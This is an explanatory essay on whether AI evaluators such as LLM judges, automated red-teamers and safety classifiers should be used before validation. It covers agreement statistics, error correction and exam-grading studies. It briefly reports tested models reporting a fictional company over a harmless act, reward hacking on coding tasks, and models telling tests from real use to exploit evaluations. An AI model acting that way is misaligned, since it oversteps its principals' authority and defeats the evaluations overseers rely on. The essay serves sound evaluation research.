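# Should AI evaluators be used before they have been validated?

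## What an immature evaluator is and what a provisional result is for

An AI evaluator is an AI tool that judges or tests the output of another system, most often another AI system. Developers use evaluators to find faults in a chatbot's answers, to choose between two versions of a model, or to look for dangerous behavior before a release. People used to do most of this by hand. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) counted evaluation methods in 3,334 conference papers on systems that generate text in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* Before 2023, fewer than 1% of the papers used a language model as a judge. In 2025, 46% did, and the share using human evaluation had fallen to 43%. Of the 679 papers that used an AI judge over the whole period, 254 reported checking it against human judgments. Some of the others may have relied on checks by other people.

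Validating an evaluator means measuring its errors against trusted judgments for its intended use. An evaluator is immature if its error rates for its current use are unknown or known to be high. A provisional result is one from an immature evaluator, issued on the understanding that it may be wrong and that its issuer may withdraw it. People disagree about whether immature evaluators should produce provisional results at all, and for whom.

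### Three kinds of evaluator

A model grader, also called an LLM judge, is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide for software teams, describes one used at the software company Honeycomb, which built an assistant that turns a plain-English request, such as one for all activity from a given internet address, into a database query. The grader receives the request, the query, guidelines and some worked examples from an expert, and returns "good" or "bad" with a short critique. The expert marks the same queries, and the developers rewrite the grader's prompt until the grader and the expert agree well enough.

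An automated red-teamer is an AI tool that searches for inputs that make another system behave badly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released one called Petri in October 2025. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language, an "auditor" model invents the setting and simulates the users and software tools, and a "judge" model scores the transcript. In one set of scenarios, the model being tested worked for a fictional company and found evidence of wrongdoing in the company's files. Some models tried to report the company even when the supposed crime was dumping clean water into the ocean.

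A scoring classifier is a model that gives an item a label or a score, such as "harmful" or "AI-written". HarmBench, a public test set, contains 24 language models' replies to requests for help with things like cybercrime and harassment. Three people marked whether the model complied in each reply, and a classifier has to reproduce those marks. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, used prompted language models for this task, so the categories of classifier and model grader overlap. A small model trained for one label does the same work much faster, which makes it suitable for screening live traffic.

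### Why people use them early

Human grading is slow and expensive. In a small pilot by Dev and colleagues, three administrative assistants spent about five hours grading 47 school essays. The best automated grader did at least as well and, by a rough estimate, used less than a thousandth as much time and money. Matching three untrained graders is a low standard, and Dev and colleagues still urge anyone building a benchmark to check the automated grader against domain experts before deploying it. But experts cost more than administrative assistants, and there may be few of them in specialized subjects.

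The systems under test also change quickly. A new language model arrives every few weeks, according to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project page from the National University of Singapore, and each time developers have to decide whether to switch. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, needed five weeks to test 21 AI judges, even though they used human labels that others had already collected. A study that has to collect its own labels can easily finish after the model that prompted it has a successor. An evaluator validated on the old model may then miss things in the new one, because models now more often tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report*.

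### What validation measures

The trusted judgments usually come from people who know the subject. The best are blind labels, which a person makes without sight of the evaluator's output. Suppose experts label 1,000 chatbot replies blind, and an evaluator then goes through the same replies, with this result:

| | Experts: harmful | Experts: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator flags the reply | 40 | 10 | 50 |
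| Evaluator lets it pass | 60 | 890 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of replies on which the two give the same answer, here 40 plus 890 out of 1,000, or 93%. An evaluator that never flagged anything would score 90%, so 93% is less impressive than it sounds.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Its formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. Here the experts call 10% of replies harmful and the evaluator flags 5%. By chance, both would say "harmful" on 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of replies and "harmless" on 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%, so pₑ is 86%. Kappa is then (0.93 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, which is what the evaluator that never flags anything gets.

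Kappa still does not tell us which way the evaluator errs. For that there are three further measures:

- Sensitivity is the share of truly bad items that the evaluator flags: 40 of 100, or 40%.
- Specificity is the share of good items that it leaves unflagged: 890 of 900, or about 99%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly bad: 40 of 50, or 80%.

This evaluator rarely flags a harmless reply, but it misses most of the harmful ones. The 93% figure shows neither fact. Precision also varies with how common bad items are, which considerably affects how useful an early signal is.

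Raw agreement can differ widely from the other measures in practice. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared failures of AI systems from two providers and found them in the same category 95.1% of the time. But a single category held more than 96% of each provider's failures, so chance alone would have given 93.0% agreement, and kappa was only 0.29. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), AI validators checked language test items and nearly always agreed with the labels the test makers intended. Most of those labels were right, so the validators looked accurate, but they found between 9% and 20% of the flawed items, while a single human judge found 47%.

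Kappa can also mislead when one label dominates, as often happens in safety evaluation, because it may come out low even though two judges hardly ever differ. For that reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside it. It is sensible to publish the whole table of agreements and disagreements. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of work on AI search, calls for agreement, sensitivity, specificity and the pattern of disagreements, and accepts an AI judge only "as a measured instrument, not as an unexamined source of truth". A judge's errors bias its raw scores, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, but someone who has the error rates can correct for them.

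Consistency is a poor substitute for validation. Norman and colleagues showed judges pairs of answers in both orders. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, gave nearly the same verdicts each time it saw the same material, but it repeatedly favored one position, and its choices between first and second place were 19 percentage points away from an even split.

The trusted judgments also need some scrutiny. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts 51% of the time. The judge's accuracy therefore depends on what one counts as the correct answer. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that studies collect human judgments so unevenly, with vague instructions and shifting definitions, that a good match with them may prove little.

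### Mature for one use, immature for another

Nobody can validate an evaluator in general. Norman and colleagues ranked their 21 judges on several test sets. The model Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, where the task is to predict which of two answers human experts prefer, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. A team that had picked it for the first task and then quietly given it the second would have had one of the worst judges available, with a validation result to show for it. (MT-Bench scores bunch closely together, which exaggerates the jump in rank.)

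Petri is a subtler case, because it may well be mature enough to find examples of reward hacking and still be too immature to measure how common it is. It was first used for exploration, to find scenarios in which a model misbehaves. Its error rate hardly matters there, because a person can read each transcript it turns up and see whether the misbehavior is real. Researchers have since used it to measure how often models misbehave, and nobody can check a rate by reading one transcript. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested how far such measurements depend on the setup. They measured reward hacking, which in their tests meant using unintended workarounds on coding tasks that could not be done honestly. Scores ran from 1 to 10, and the models under test were the same throughout. When they gave the auditor a sample codebase to draw on, the average for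 one pairing of auditor and target fell from 4.8 to 1.3. When they gave it records of the target's behavior on a related benchmark, the average for one pairing rose from 1.7 to 6.1, and much of that rise appeared even when the auditor got only the benchmark's abstract.

### The ladder of uses

It helps to set out the uses of a score in rough order of consequence.

| Use | What the score decides | What an error does |
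|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Which outputs a developer reads next | Wastes an hour, or hides a bug |
| Monitoring | When a running system gets a closer look | Raises a false alarm, or lets a fault run on |
| Comparing versions | Which version the team keeps | Puts the worse version into use |
| Published ranking | How outsiders see rival systems | Misleads buyers and regulators |
| Release gate | Whether a system goes out | Lets out a dangerous system, or blocks a sound one |
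| Training reward | What a model learns to do more of | Builds the error into the model |

A gate is a rule for releasing or blocking something based on its score. A training reward is a score used to adjust a model during training. For example, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* explains that in Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model picks the less harmful of two replies and its choices become training data.

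The main difference higher up the order is that people read less of the output before a score takes effect. A developer who debugs with a grader looks at the flagged output and can dismiss the flag. Training may produce far too many scores for anyone to look at. The order is rough, since a monitor on a dangerous system can matter more than a ranking that nobody reads.

A single tool can have several uses, some closer to a release decision than others. Petri's launch included a chart comparing models from several developers, in which Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on overall misaligned behavior. According to Anthropic, Petri has also been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. That is not quite a release gate, because an assessment can inform a decision without any rule tying the score to the outcome.

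### Three ways a provisional result can do harm

Some of the harm from a wrong score comes from its influence on the people who read it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output without checking it enough, or to overlook what the system missed. Anchoring is the tendency for a number or answer seen first to pull later judgments toward it, which can happen even when people intend to ignore it. Experiments in which people see an AI judgment before making their own give some idea of how strong these effects are.

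Silent promotion occurs when an organization gradually comes to trust a provisional output without a decision or new evidence to justify that trust. For example, a team starts sorting bug reports by a grader's score, and someone later adds the score to a weekly summary. A year later, a manager holds back a release because the score fell, even though nobody ever decided that the grader was good enough for that.

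### The possible answers

The strictest answer is to forbid any output until validation is complete. A milder one is a silent run, in which the evaluator works on real cases and its owners record its output but do not show it to the people making decisions. Human reviewers continue to label cases without seeing the score, which provides the data validation needs, but the score brings no immediate benefit. A third option is to show the output only to a restricted group, such as the engineers who built the evaluator and know its failings. A fourth is to show it to anyone, marked as provisional. The last is unrestricted use, in which people treat the score like any other.

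The answer can differ for each use of an evaluator. For example, one could let engineers debug with an immature grader but forbid using it as a release gate.

The case for forbidding unvalidated evaluators is that a wrong answer can be worse than none. Stephen Hahn, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, said this of inaccurate coronavirus tests in April 2020, as Dugyala (2020) reported in *US still falling short on coronavirus testing*. People stay careful when they know they have no result. Once they have one, they stop being careful, and they tend to repeat the number without the warning attached to it. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* applies the argument to AI graders that share the blind spots of the system they grade. Such a grader gives high, confident scores, which seem better than nothing but create "a false sense of security" that may lead a company to deploy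 an inferior system. Chehbouni and colleagues add that AI judges have already been adopted faster than the evidence supports, so a permissive rule would approve a practice that nobody has justified.

The argument for allowing immature evaluators is that the realistic alternative is seldom a validated one, and is more often a handful of human checks, or nothing, while the system under test goes into use anyway. Anthropic called its first Petri results "very provisional and extremely valuable", reasoning that even coarse measurements help people decide where to look. A confirmed example of bad behavior is useful whatever the tool's error rate, because people can read the transcript. Delay also does harm. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments facing AI risks: acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society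 exposed. Anyone with an unvalidated score faces a smaller version of this dilemma, and the effect of using the score depends largely on what they would have done without it. A bad score does damage if they would otherwise have held off or looked harder, but even a poor one may prevent harm if they would otherwise have gone ahead with no evidence.

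## What an early, error-prone signal is worth in theory

A general result in decision theory supports looking at an early score. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal reasoner always prefers collecting free evidence before a decision to ignoring it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

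In the proof, someone has to choose between several acts. Without further evidence, they would choose act A, which has the highest expected payoff. But before choosing, they see the result of an experiment.

1. Whatever the result, A is still available.
2. After each possible result they choose the act that looks best given that result. Its expected payoff is at least as high as A's.
3. If we average A's expected payoff over all the possible results, weighting each by its probability, we get back the figure we started with.
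4. Looking first therefore has an expected payoff at least as high as choosing A at once. It is higher if some possible result would make another act better than A.

In symbols, Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ E[U(a) | e] ≥ maxₐ E[U(a)], where e is a result, a is an act and U is the payoff.

David Blackwell showed in the early 1950s that one experiment is at least as useful as another to every decision maker exactly when adding random noise to the first could produce the second. An evaluator that gave the expert's verdict with random errors mixed in would therefore be worth no more than the expert's own verdict, but by Good's argument its value would never be negative.

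A worked example shows how much a poor signal can be worth. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts of an AI system at work (1%) are bad. An evaluator with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 90 of the bad transcripts and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 90 of its 585 flags are right, a precision of 15%. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) gives almost the same calculation for a rare disease. In that example, a positive result from a 95% accurate test is right 16% of the time, though most people expect about 95%.

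Suppose a team has 10,000 transcripts, 100 of them bad, and that reading a transcript costs $1 while missing a bad one costs $50. Reading everything would cost $10,000 and reading nothing would cost $5,000, so without an evaluator the team reads nothing. Now suppose an evaluator flags 585 transcripts, including 90 of the bad ones. Reading only those costs $585, and missing the other ten bad ones costs $500, for a total of $1,085. The evaluator cuts the team's loss by nearly four fifths, even though most of its flags are wrong.

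### What the proof takes for granted

Good's reasoner uses no resources to get the evidence, knows how much weight it deserves, and changes nothing else by looking at it. Each of these conditions may fail when the evidence comes from an immature evaluator.

How much weight to give a flag depends on the evaluator's error rates, which nobody has measured. The theorem still holds, because an ideal reasoner who is unsure of the error rates assigns probabilities to them too, and by those probabilities cannot expect to do worse by looking at the evaluator's output. But if those probabilities are inaccurate, someone who knew the evaluator better might expect the reasoner to do worse.

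Suppose a missed bad transcript costs 200 instead of 50. Without the evaluator, the team now reads all 10,000 transcripts, at a cost of 10,000, and misses nothing. If it trusts the evaluator and reads only the flagged transcripts, it expects a cost of 585 plus 2,000, or 2,585. But if the sensitivity is really 40%, the evaluator flags 535 transcripts and passes 60 bad ones, so the actual cost is 535 plus 12,000, or 12,535. The team would have done better without the evaluator, although its decision was correct given what it believed.

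Anchoring also keeps real people from weighing evidence as Good's reasoner does. And looking at an early signal may affect later evidence. If reviewers see a score before they label a transcript, their label is no longer an independent check on the evaluator.

So the theorem does not settle whether to release provisional results, but anyone who would forbid their release needs to explain which of the theorem's conditions fails and how much damage that does.

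### Correcting a rate with known error rates

In the example, the team used each flag to decide what to read. People often want to know how frequently the system misbehaves instead, but the evaluator flags 5.85% of the transcripts, nearly six times the true rate of misbehavior.

Someone who knows the error rates can undo this. If π is the true rate, the flagged share p consists of correct flags and false ones: p = π · Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp), where Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978:

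π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here that is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85, or exactly 1%.

If the true specificity is 93% but the team still assumes 95%, the evaluator flags 693 good transcripts and 90 bad ones, so p is 7.83% and the formula gives 0.0283 / 0.85, or 3.3%. The two-point error in specificity more than triples the estimate. If the true specificity is 96%, the flagged share drops to 4.86% and the estimate is slightly below zero, which is meaningless. Replacing negative estimates with zero introduces its own bias. In simulations, *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found that the truncated estimate was too high when the true rate was at most 5% and the specificity at most 95%, and the worked example falls in that range.

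A two-point error in the specificity is realistic, because even if experts label 400 good transcripts to measure it, the 95% margin of error is about two points either way. That alone gives an estimated rate of 1% a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

Gelman and Carpenter describe a case in which this mattered. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies, and 50 tested positive. After adjusting for the makeup of the sample, the researchers estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, which implied 50 to 85 times as many infections as reported cases and a low death rate. They based the test's specificity on 401 samples known to be negative, of which 399 tested negative. Gelman and Carpenter accounted for the uncertainty in that figure, without adjusting for the sample's makeup, and got an interval of 0 to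 1.8%, so nearly all the positives could have been false.

That test had at least had some validation. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most pipelines that use AI judges either treat the judge's output as the truth or apply rough fixes, such as asking the judge several times.

### Error rates that move

The correction also assumes that the error rates stay the same wherever it is used. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, measured a GPT-5.4 classifier's errors on 164 pairs of items and used them to correct results for 65,704 pairs. It lists constant error rates among its assumptions. Lee and colleagues show that their correction for AI judges stays valid on new data under the mild assumption that, roughly, the judge's errors may depend on whether an answer is correct but on nothing else about the answer or the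 model that wrote it.

An AI evaluator's errors are often uneven across the cases it judges. In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) had ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2 code interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their children. The models' errors varied with the characteristics of the person interviewed, so a single error rate would have misdescribed them. Those were 2023 models on an unusually subtle task, but the researchers' practical point applies to any model, since even finding out whether the errors are uneven takes expert labels.

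Comparisons between systems are even more fragile. The denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the truth. Because the formula divides by J, a low J magnifies any mistake about the error rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J for AI judges that marked two models' answers to exam-style questions. In biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. In a biology comparison, using one model's error rates to correct both models' scores, which saves labels, gave a confident estimate with the wrong sign, so the better model appeared to be the worse one. In some of Fiedler's simulations, the shared correction did worse than no correction.

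Correcting for a presumed bias without labels is no safer. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that discounting length made an AI judge worse at picking out the best summaries in one set with human quality scores, where the longer summaries were better. The correction was meant to offset AI judges' known tendency to favor long answers.

### Correcting with a random set of labels

Prediction-powered inference avoids the need to know the error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it as a way to combine a few trusted labels with many machine predictions, without any assumptions about the system that makes the predictions. Experts label a small random sample blind. The evaluator scores that sample and a much larger unlabeled set. The estimate of the true rate is then

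θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

The first term is the average machine score f over the N unlabeled items. The second is the average gap between the expert's label y and the machine score over the n labeled items.

In the case where the Rogan-Gladen correction failed, the evaluator has an unknown specificity of 93% and flags 7.8% of the large set. In a typical random sample of 1,000 transcripts, experts find 10 bad ones and the evaluator flags 78, so it overstates the rate by 6.8 percentage points. Subtracting that from 7.8% gives an estimate of 1%. The sample must be random and come from the system under test, because the evaluator's error rates can differ on other data.

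The estimate is right on average, but any one estimate may be far off. When bad transcripts are rare and false flags are common, the gap is noisy, and the machine scores can add more noise than they remove. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the scores a weight λ:

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ yᵢ + λ [ (1/N) Σ f(xⱼ) − (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) ]

With λ = 0 this is the experts' count, and with λ = 1 it is the original method. The best value of λ depends on how closely the scores correlate with the labels. In the worked example, with the specificity back at 95%, it is about 0.15, so each flag counts as roughly a seventh of a bad transcript.

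How much does this gain? With ample machine scores and the best weight, n labels are worth about n / (1 − r²) labels, where r is the correlation between score and label. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give formulas that yield r² from the base rate, sensitivity and specificity. An r² of 0.5 halves the number of labels needed. In the worked example r² is only 0.13. With 1,000 random labels and as many machine scores as anyone could want, the formulas give approximately these results:

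| Method | Margin of error (95%) | Number of labels that would do as well alone |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' count alone | ±0.62 points | 1,000 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with error rates estimated from the labels | ±1.60 points | 150 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | ±1.36 points | 210 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | ±0.58 points | 1,150 |

Two of the three ways of using the evaluator are much worse than ignoring it, and the best adds the equivalent of 150 labels. The two poor methods rank in the order that theory predicts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the unweighted prediction-powered estimate has a smaller variance in large samples than Rogan-Gladen.

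The gain is small because bad transcripts are rare. If half of the transcripts were bad, the same evaluator would have an r² of 0.72, and 1,000 labels used with it would be as informative as about 3,600 without it. An evaluator with the same sensitivity and specificity can therefore save much of the labeling for a common fault and almost none for a rare one.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the method on machine translation, estimating which of two systems people rate higher and by how much. When they computed 95% confidence intervals from one AI grader's scores alone, the intervals were very narrow and contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Combining the scores with human labels through prediction-powered inference brought this close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from the human labels alone.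 An interval around an uncorrected score can therefore be narrow because the grader scored many items, even if the grader is biased. Gao and colleagues also caution that with few labels the standard significance test can detect differences that don't exist, and they propose a more robust test.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that for yes-or-no scores and randomly drawn labels, no unbiased method has a lower variance than the weighted prediction-powered estimate. No unbiased correction can therefore raise the effective sample size above n / (1 − r²).

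They then showed that when the judge is no better than the system it judges, even an unlimited supply of machine scores can at most double the value of the labels. Let b be the share of items on which the evaluated system does well. If the judge's raw agreement with the ground truth is at least 0.5 and no higher than b, then r² is at most 0.5, which gives the factor of two.

Dorner and colleagues were thinking of new models that surpass their judges, but the condition holds much more widely when misbehavior is rare. In the worked example, the system behaves well on 99% of the transcripts and the evaluator's verdict is right on about 95%, so the condition is met. It would not be met if the evaluator were wrong on fewer than 1% of transcripts. This is because an evaluator that errs on 5% of transcripts is an imprecise tool for measuring something that happens in 1% of them.

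Actual gains are often smaller than the limit allows. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible gain for several judges on a multiple-choice test and on a set of chatbot comparisons. The gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Graded scores gave a somewhat higher gain than yes-or-no verdicts, but it was still below two for the strongest models.

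This limit doesn't always apply. Some tasks are much easier to judge than to do, so the judge may be more accurate than the system. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the system, the ceiling rises to 2/ε, so a judge with half the system's error rate could at best quadruple the value of the labels. The theorem also covers only labels drawn uniformly at random, and experts can instead focus on the cases the evaluator has flagged.

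### Found failures and clean results

A person can check a problem that an evaluator flags. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of conversations, a first round of review raised 147 suspected problems, and a second reviewer, whose job was to refute them, confirmed 85. Those 85 are real problems however careless the first round was. The same is true of the transcripts of misbehavior that a red-teamer such as Petri finds. This assumes that a reader can recognize the failure, which is doubtful for, say, a subtle mistake in a long proof.

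When an evaluator flags nothing, reviewers have no flags to check, even if there are defects. In another batch, the ordering system's automatic gate passed all 100 conversations, but human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate could fail a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule, so a pass was very weak evidence of quality. Statistical correction does not help here, because with no flags, p is zero and the Rogan-Gladen estimate is zero or negative, whatever the true rate is.

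The value of a clean result depends on the tool's coverage, which is the chance that it would find a serious flaw if there was one. Suppose that before the test a flaw is as likely as not. If coverage is 90%, finding nothing lowers the probability of a flaw from 50% to 9%. If coverage is 20%, the probability falls only to 44%. Nobody knows whether an immature red-teamer's coverage is high or low, so a clean result from one may be almost no evidence of safety.

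A team can use this asymmetry to learn more from a fixed amount of reading. Suppose it has time to read 1,000 of the 10,000 transcripts. If it picks them at random, it will find about 10 bad ones and can place the true rate between roughly 0.5% and 1.8%. If it instead reads all 585 flagged transcripts, it will find 90 bad ones and can still read a random sample of 415 from the 9,415 that the evaluator passed. Most likely none of those 415 is bad. If so, by a standard rule of thumb, the team can be 95% confident that at most 3/415, or 0.7%, of the passed transcripts are bad, which is 68 transcripts. The true rate is therefore between 0.9% and about 1.6%. The team gets a tighter estimate and nine times as many bad examples to learn from, without assuming anything about the evaluator's sensitivity or specificity.

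The upper limit depends on the readers noticing what is wrong. Zhang and colleagues had two people label the same 80 conversations blind. One marked 15 as defective and the other marked 9. Eight conversations were on both lists, and most of the others had real defects that one person had missed.

### When a weak signal justifies caution

A precaution is worth taking when the chance of harm, multiplied by the size of the harm, exceeds the burden of the precaution, so whether to act on a flag depends on more than probability. In the worked example, the precaution is reading a transcript. Without an evaluator, a given transcript has a 1% chance of being bad, so reading it is worthwhile if the harm from a miss is more than 100 times the burden of reading. After a flag, the chance is 15% and the threshold falls to 6.5 times. After a pass, the chance is about 0.1% and the threshold rises to about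 940 times.

The evaluator makes no difference if the ratio is below 6.5, where the team should read no transcripts, or above 940, where it should read all of them. Between 6.5 and 100, the evaluator leads the team to read transcripts it would otherwise have skipped. Between 100 and 940, the evaluator leads the team to skip transcripts it would otherwise have read.

Mistakes about an evaluator's accuracy are much more dangerous when the team uses it to skip transcripts than when the team uses it to read more of them. At a ratio of 200, where the evaluator is a reason to skip, a sensitivity of 40% instead of the assumed 90% left the team worse off than with no evaluator, as shown earlier. At a ratio of 50, where it is a reason to read, the same mistake raises the loss from 1,085 to 3,535, still well below the 5,000 lost by reading nothing. Reading the flagged transcripts is worthwhile as long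 as the evaluator catches more than about 10 of the 100 bad ones. A team can therefore add precautions based on an immature evaluator with fairly thin evidence of its accuracy, but it needs a measured sensitivity before it drops a precaution because of a clean result.

This argument assumes that false alarms do little harm and are easy to reverse. Reading a harmless transcript takes a few minutes, and a day's delay to a release can usually be made up. Falsely accusing a student of submitting an AI-written essay is harmful and hard to take back, and with a precision of 15% most accusations would be false. False alarms also add up over many transcripts. At a specificity of 95%, a faultless system tested on 100 transcripts has a more than 99% chance of being flagged at least once, so blocking a release after any flag would block nearly everything. If someone instead had to read each flagged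 transcript before the release, that system would require about five readings.

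## How wrong evaluators prove to be when they are checked

When researchers compare AI evaluators with trusted human judgments, they find anything from close agreement to almost none. Much of the most careful recent evidence comes from exam marking, where people have already graded thousands of answers. There is less evidence on AI evaluators used to judge whether an attack on a language model has worked, but several 2026 studies measure their errors.

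### Right order, wrong level

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models from four providers grade 977 practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national exam for school leavers, and fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Scores run from 0 to 1,000. Each model's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so the models differed little by that measure. But the most lenient, Llama 3.3 70B, gave 30 points more than the human scores on average, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave 189 points less. Correlation does not reflect this gap because it stays the same when every score moves by the same amount.

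The gap can change which essays pass. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of the essays passed on the human scores but failed on those of Amazon's Nova Lite. Sunkavalli then measured Nova Lite's average gap from the human scores on 100 essays and corrected for it. About a quarter of the essays were still misclassified, with 10% wrongly failed and 16% wrongly passed. A single correction may not be enough, partly because strictness can vary with essay quality. On two of four sets of English essays, the models were harder on strong essays than on weak ones, and on another set they were harder on the weak ones.

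The human scores for the Brazilian essays came from websites where students submit practice work, and their reliability is unknown. Two trained people scored each of the 1,400 English essays. The two differed in average strictness by about 1% of the score range, while the strictest and most lenient AI graders differed by 15% to 33%. This comparison exaggerates the contrast because it sets the extremes of 11 graders against the gap between two, but on a matched measure of spread the AI graders still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people did. Averaging several runs of the same AI grader made its scores more consistent but not much more accurate.

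An evaluator can also give marks close to human marks while failing to rank the work correctly. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark 55 scripts from a physics course, each containing five short essays on subjects such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. With no guidance, the average of the models' marks was 13.4 marks out of 100 away from the human average. When the models also saw a marking guide and sample essays with their human marks, the error fell to 3.2, well below the 6.8 marks by which human markers typically differed from one another. But the rank correlation with the human marks, which measures whether better essays got higher marks, was only 0.03. The models had learned roughly what mark an essay usually gets and gave most essays a mark close to it.

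The human markers hardly agreed on the order either. The average rank correlation between two of them was 0.05, so there was almost no shared ranking for a model to reproduce. Other formats gave much better results:

| What the models marked | Sample | Rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| School and textbook questions, with the correct solution | 1,151 answers | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| University exam questions, without a solution | 771 answers | 0.61 to 0.69 |
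| Scientific plots | 1,400 plots | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| Essays, without guidance | 55 scripts | −0.01 to 0.15 |

Yeadon and colleagues attribute the difference to how clearly each task defines a good answer. A marker can check whether a plot has sensible axes and labels, but has to weigh content, structure and style against one another in an essay. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rather than students, wrote the answers to the school, textbook and exam questions, so agreement on real student work could be lower.

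### What one sentence in the prompt can do

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) tested 171 combinations of model, prompt and settings on a computer vision exam that 570 students had taken and two people had marked independently. The two human graders differed by 2.61 marks out of 35 on average. The best AI grader, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, came within 1.64 marks of the average of their scores.

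They then replaced the prompt's normal opening, which told the grader to be "strict but fair", with one that told it to be harsh, to award the minimum defensible score for flawed work, and never to give partial credit if a task did not run correctly. A teacher could easily write these instructions. With the new opening, 14 of 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were off by 8 marks or more, and three of those gave almost everyone zero. The sentence about partial credit alone made two of three models do this. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also became harsher, but their error stayed below 8 marks.

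On a second exam, taken by 1,038 machine learning students, the harsh prompt made ten of the 17 open-weight models less accurate and seven more accurate. Those seven had been marking too generously, and the harsh prompt happened to offset that. A validation study that used only the harsh prompt would not have shown that their accuracy came from two opposite errors.

The average error also doesn't show how a grader fails. Under the harsh prompt, GLM-4-32B had a lower average error on the vision exam than Gemma 3 27B (9.66 marks against 11.55), but it gave 273 of the 570 students zero on the first question, where Gemma gave nobody zero. In two runs that the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions with a zero also had a written explanation that listed partial credit. Someone reading a few explanations would have noticed the fault. Further training on about 3,900 human-graded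 examples largely removed the sensitivity to harsh prompts in five small models and made them at least as good as a human grader. However, a team with an unvalidated grader seldom has that many human-graded examples.

A mistake in the answer key has a similar effect. Yeadon and colleagues gave the models deliberately wrong solutions to the 1,151 school and textbook questions. The error in the models' average mark was 32% of the available marks, compared with 8% when they had the correct solution and 13% when they had none. On five questions worth several marks, all five models gave zero to an answer that people had given full marks.

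### Could the judge replace a human grader?

Comparing an evaluator's error with the disagreement between people can favor the evaluator. Averaging two human graders' scores cancels some of their individual errors, so an AI grader measured against the average has an advantage over two people measured against each other. Habibullah and colleagues therefore retested the six AI setups that had matched or beaten the human figure on the vision exam, using a statistic that treats the AI as a third grader. Three were better than a human grader and three were about equal. In Sunkavalli's study, the best AI grader had a smaller error than the two trained humans had against each other on only one of the four sets of English essays.

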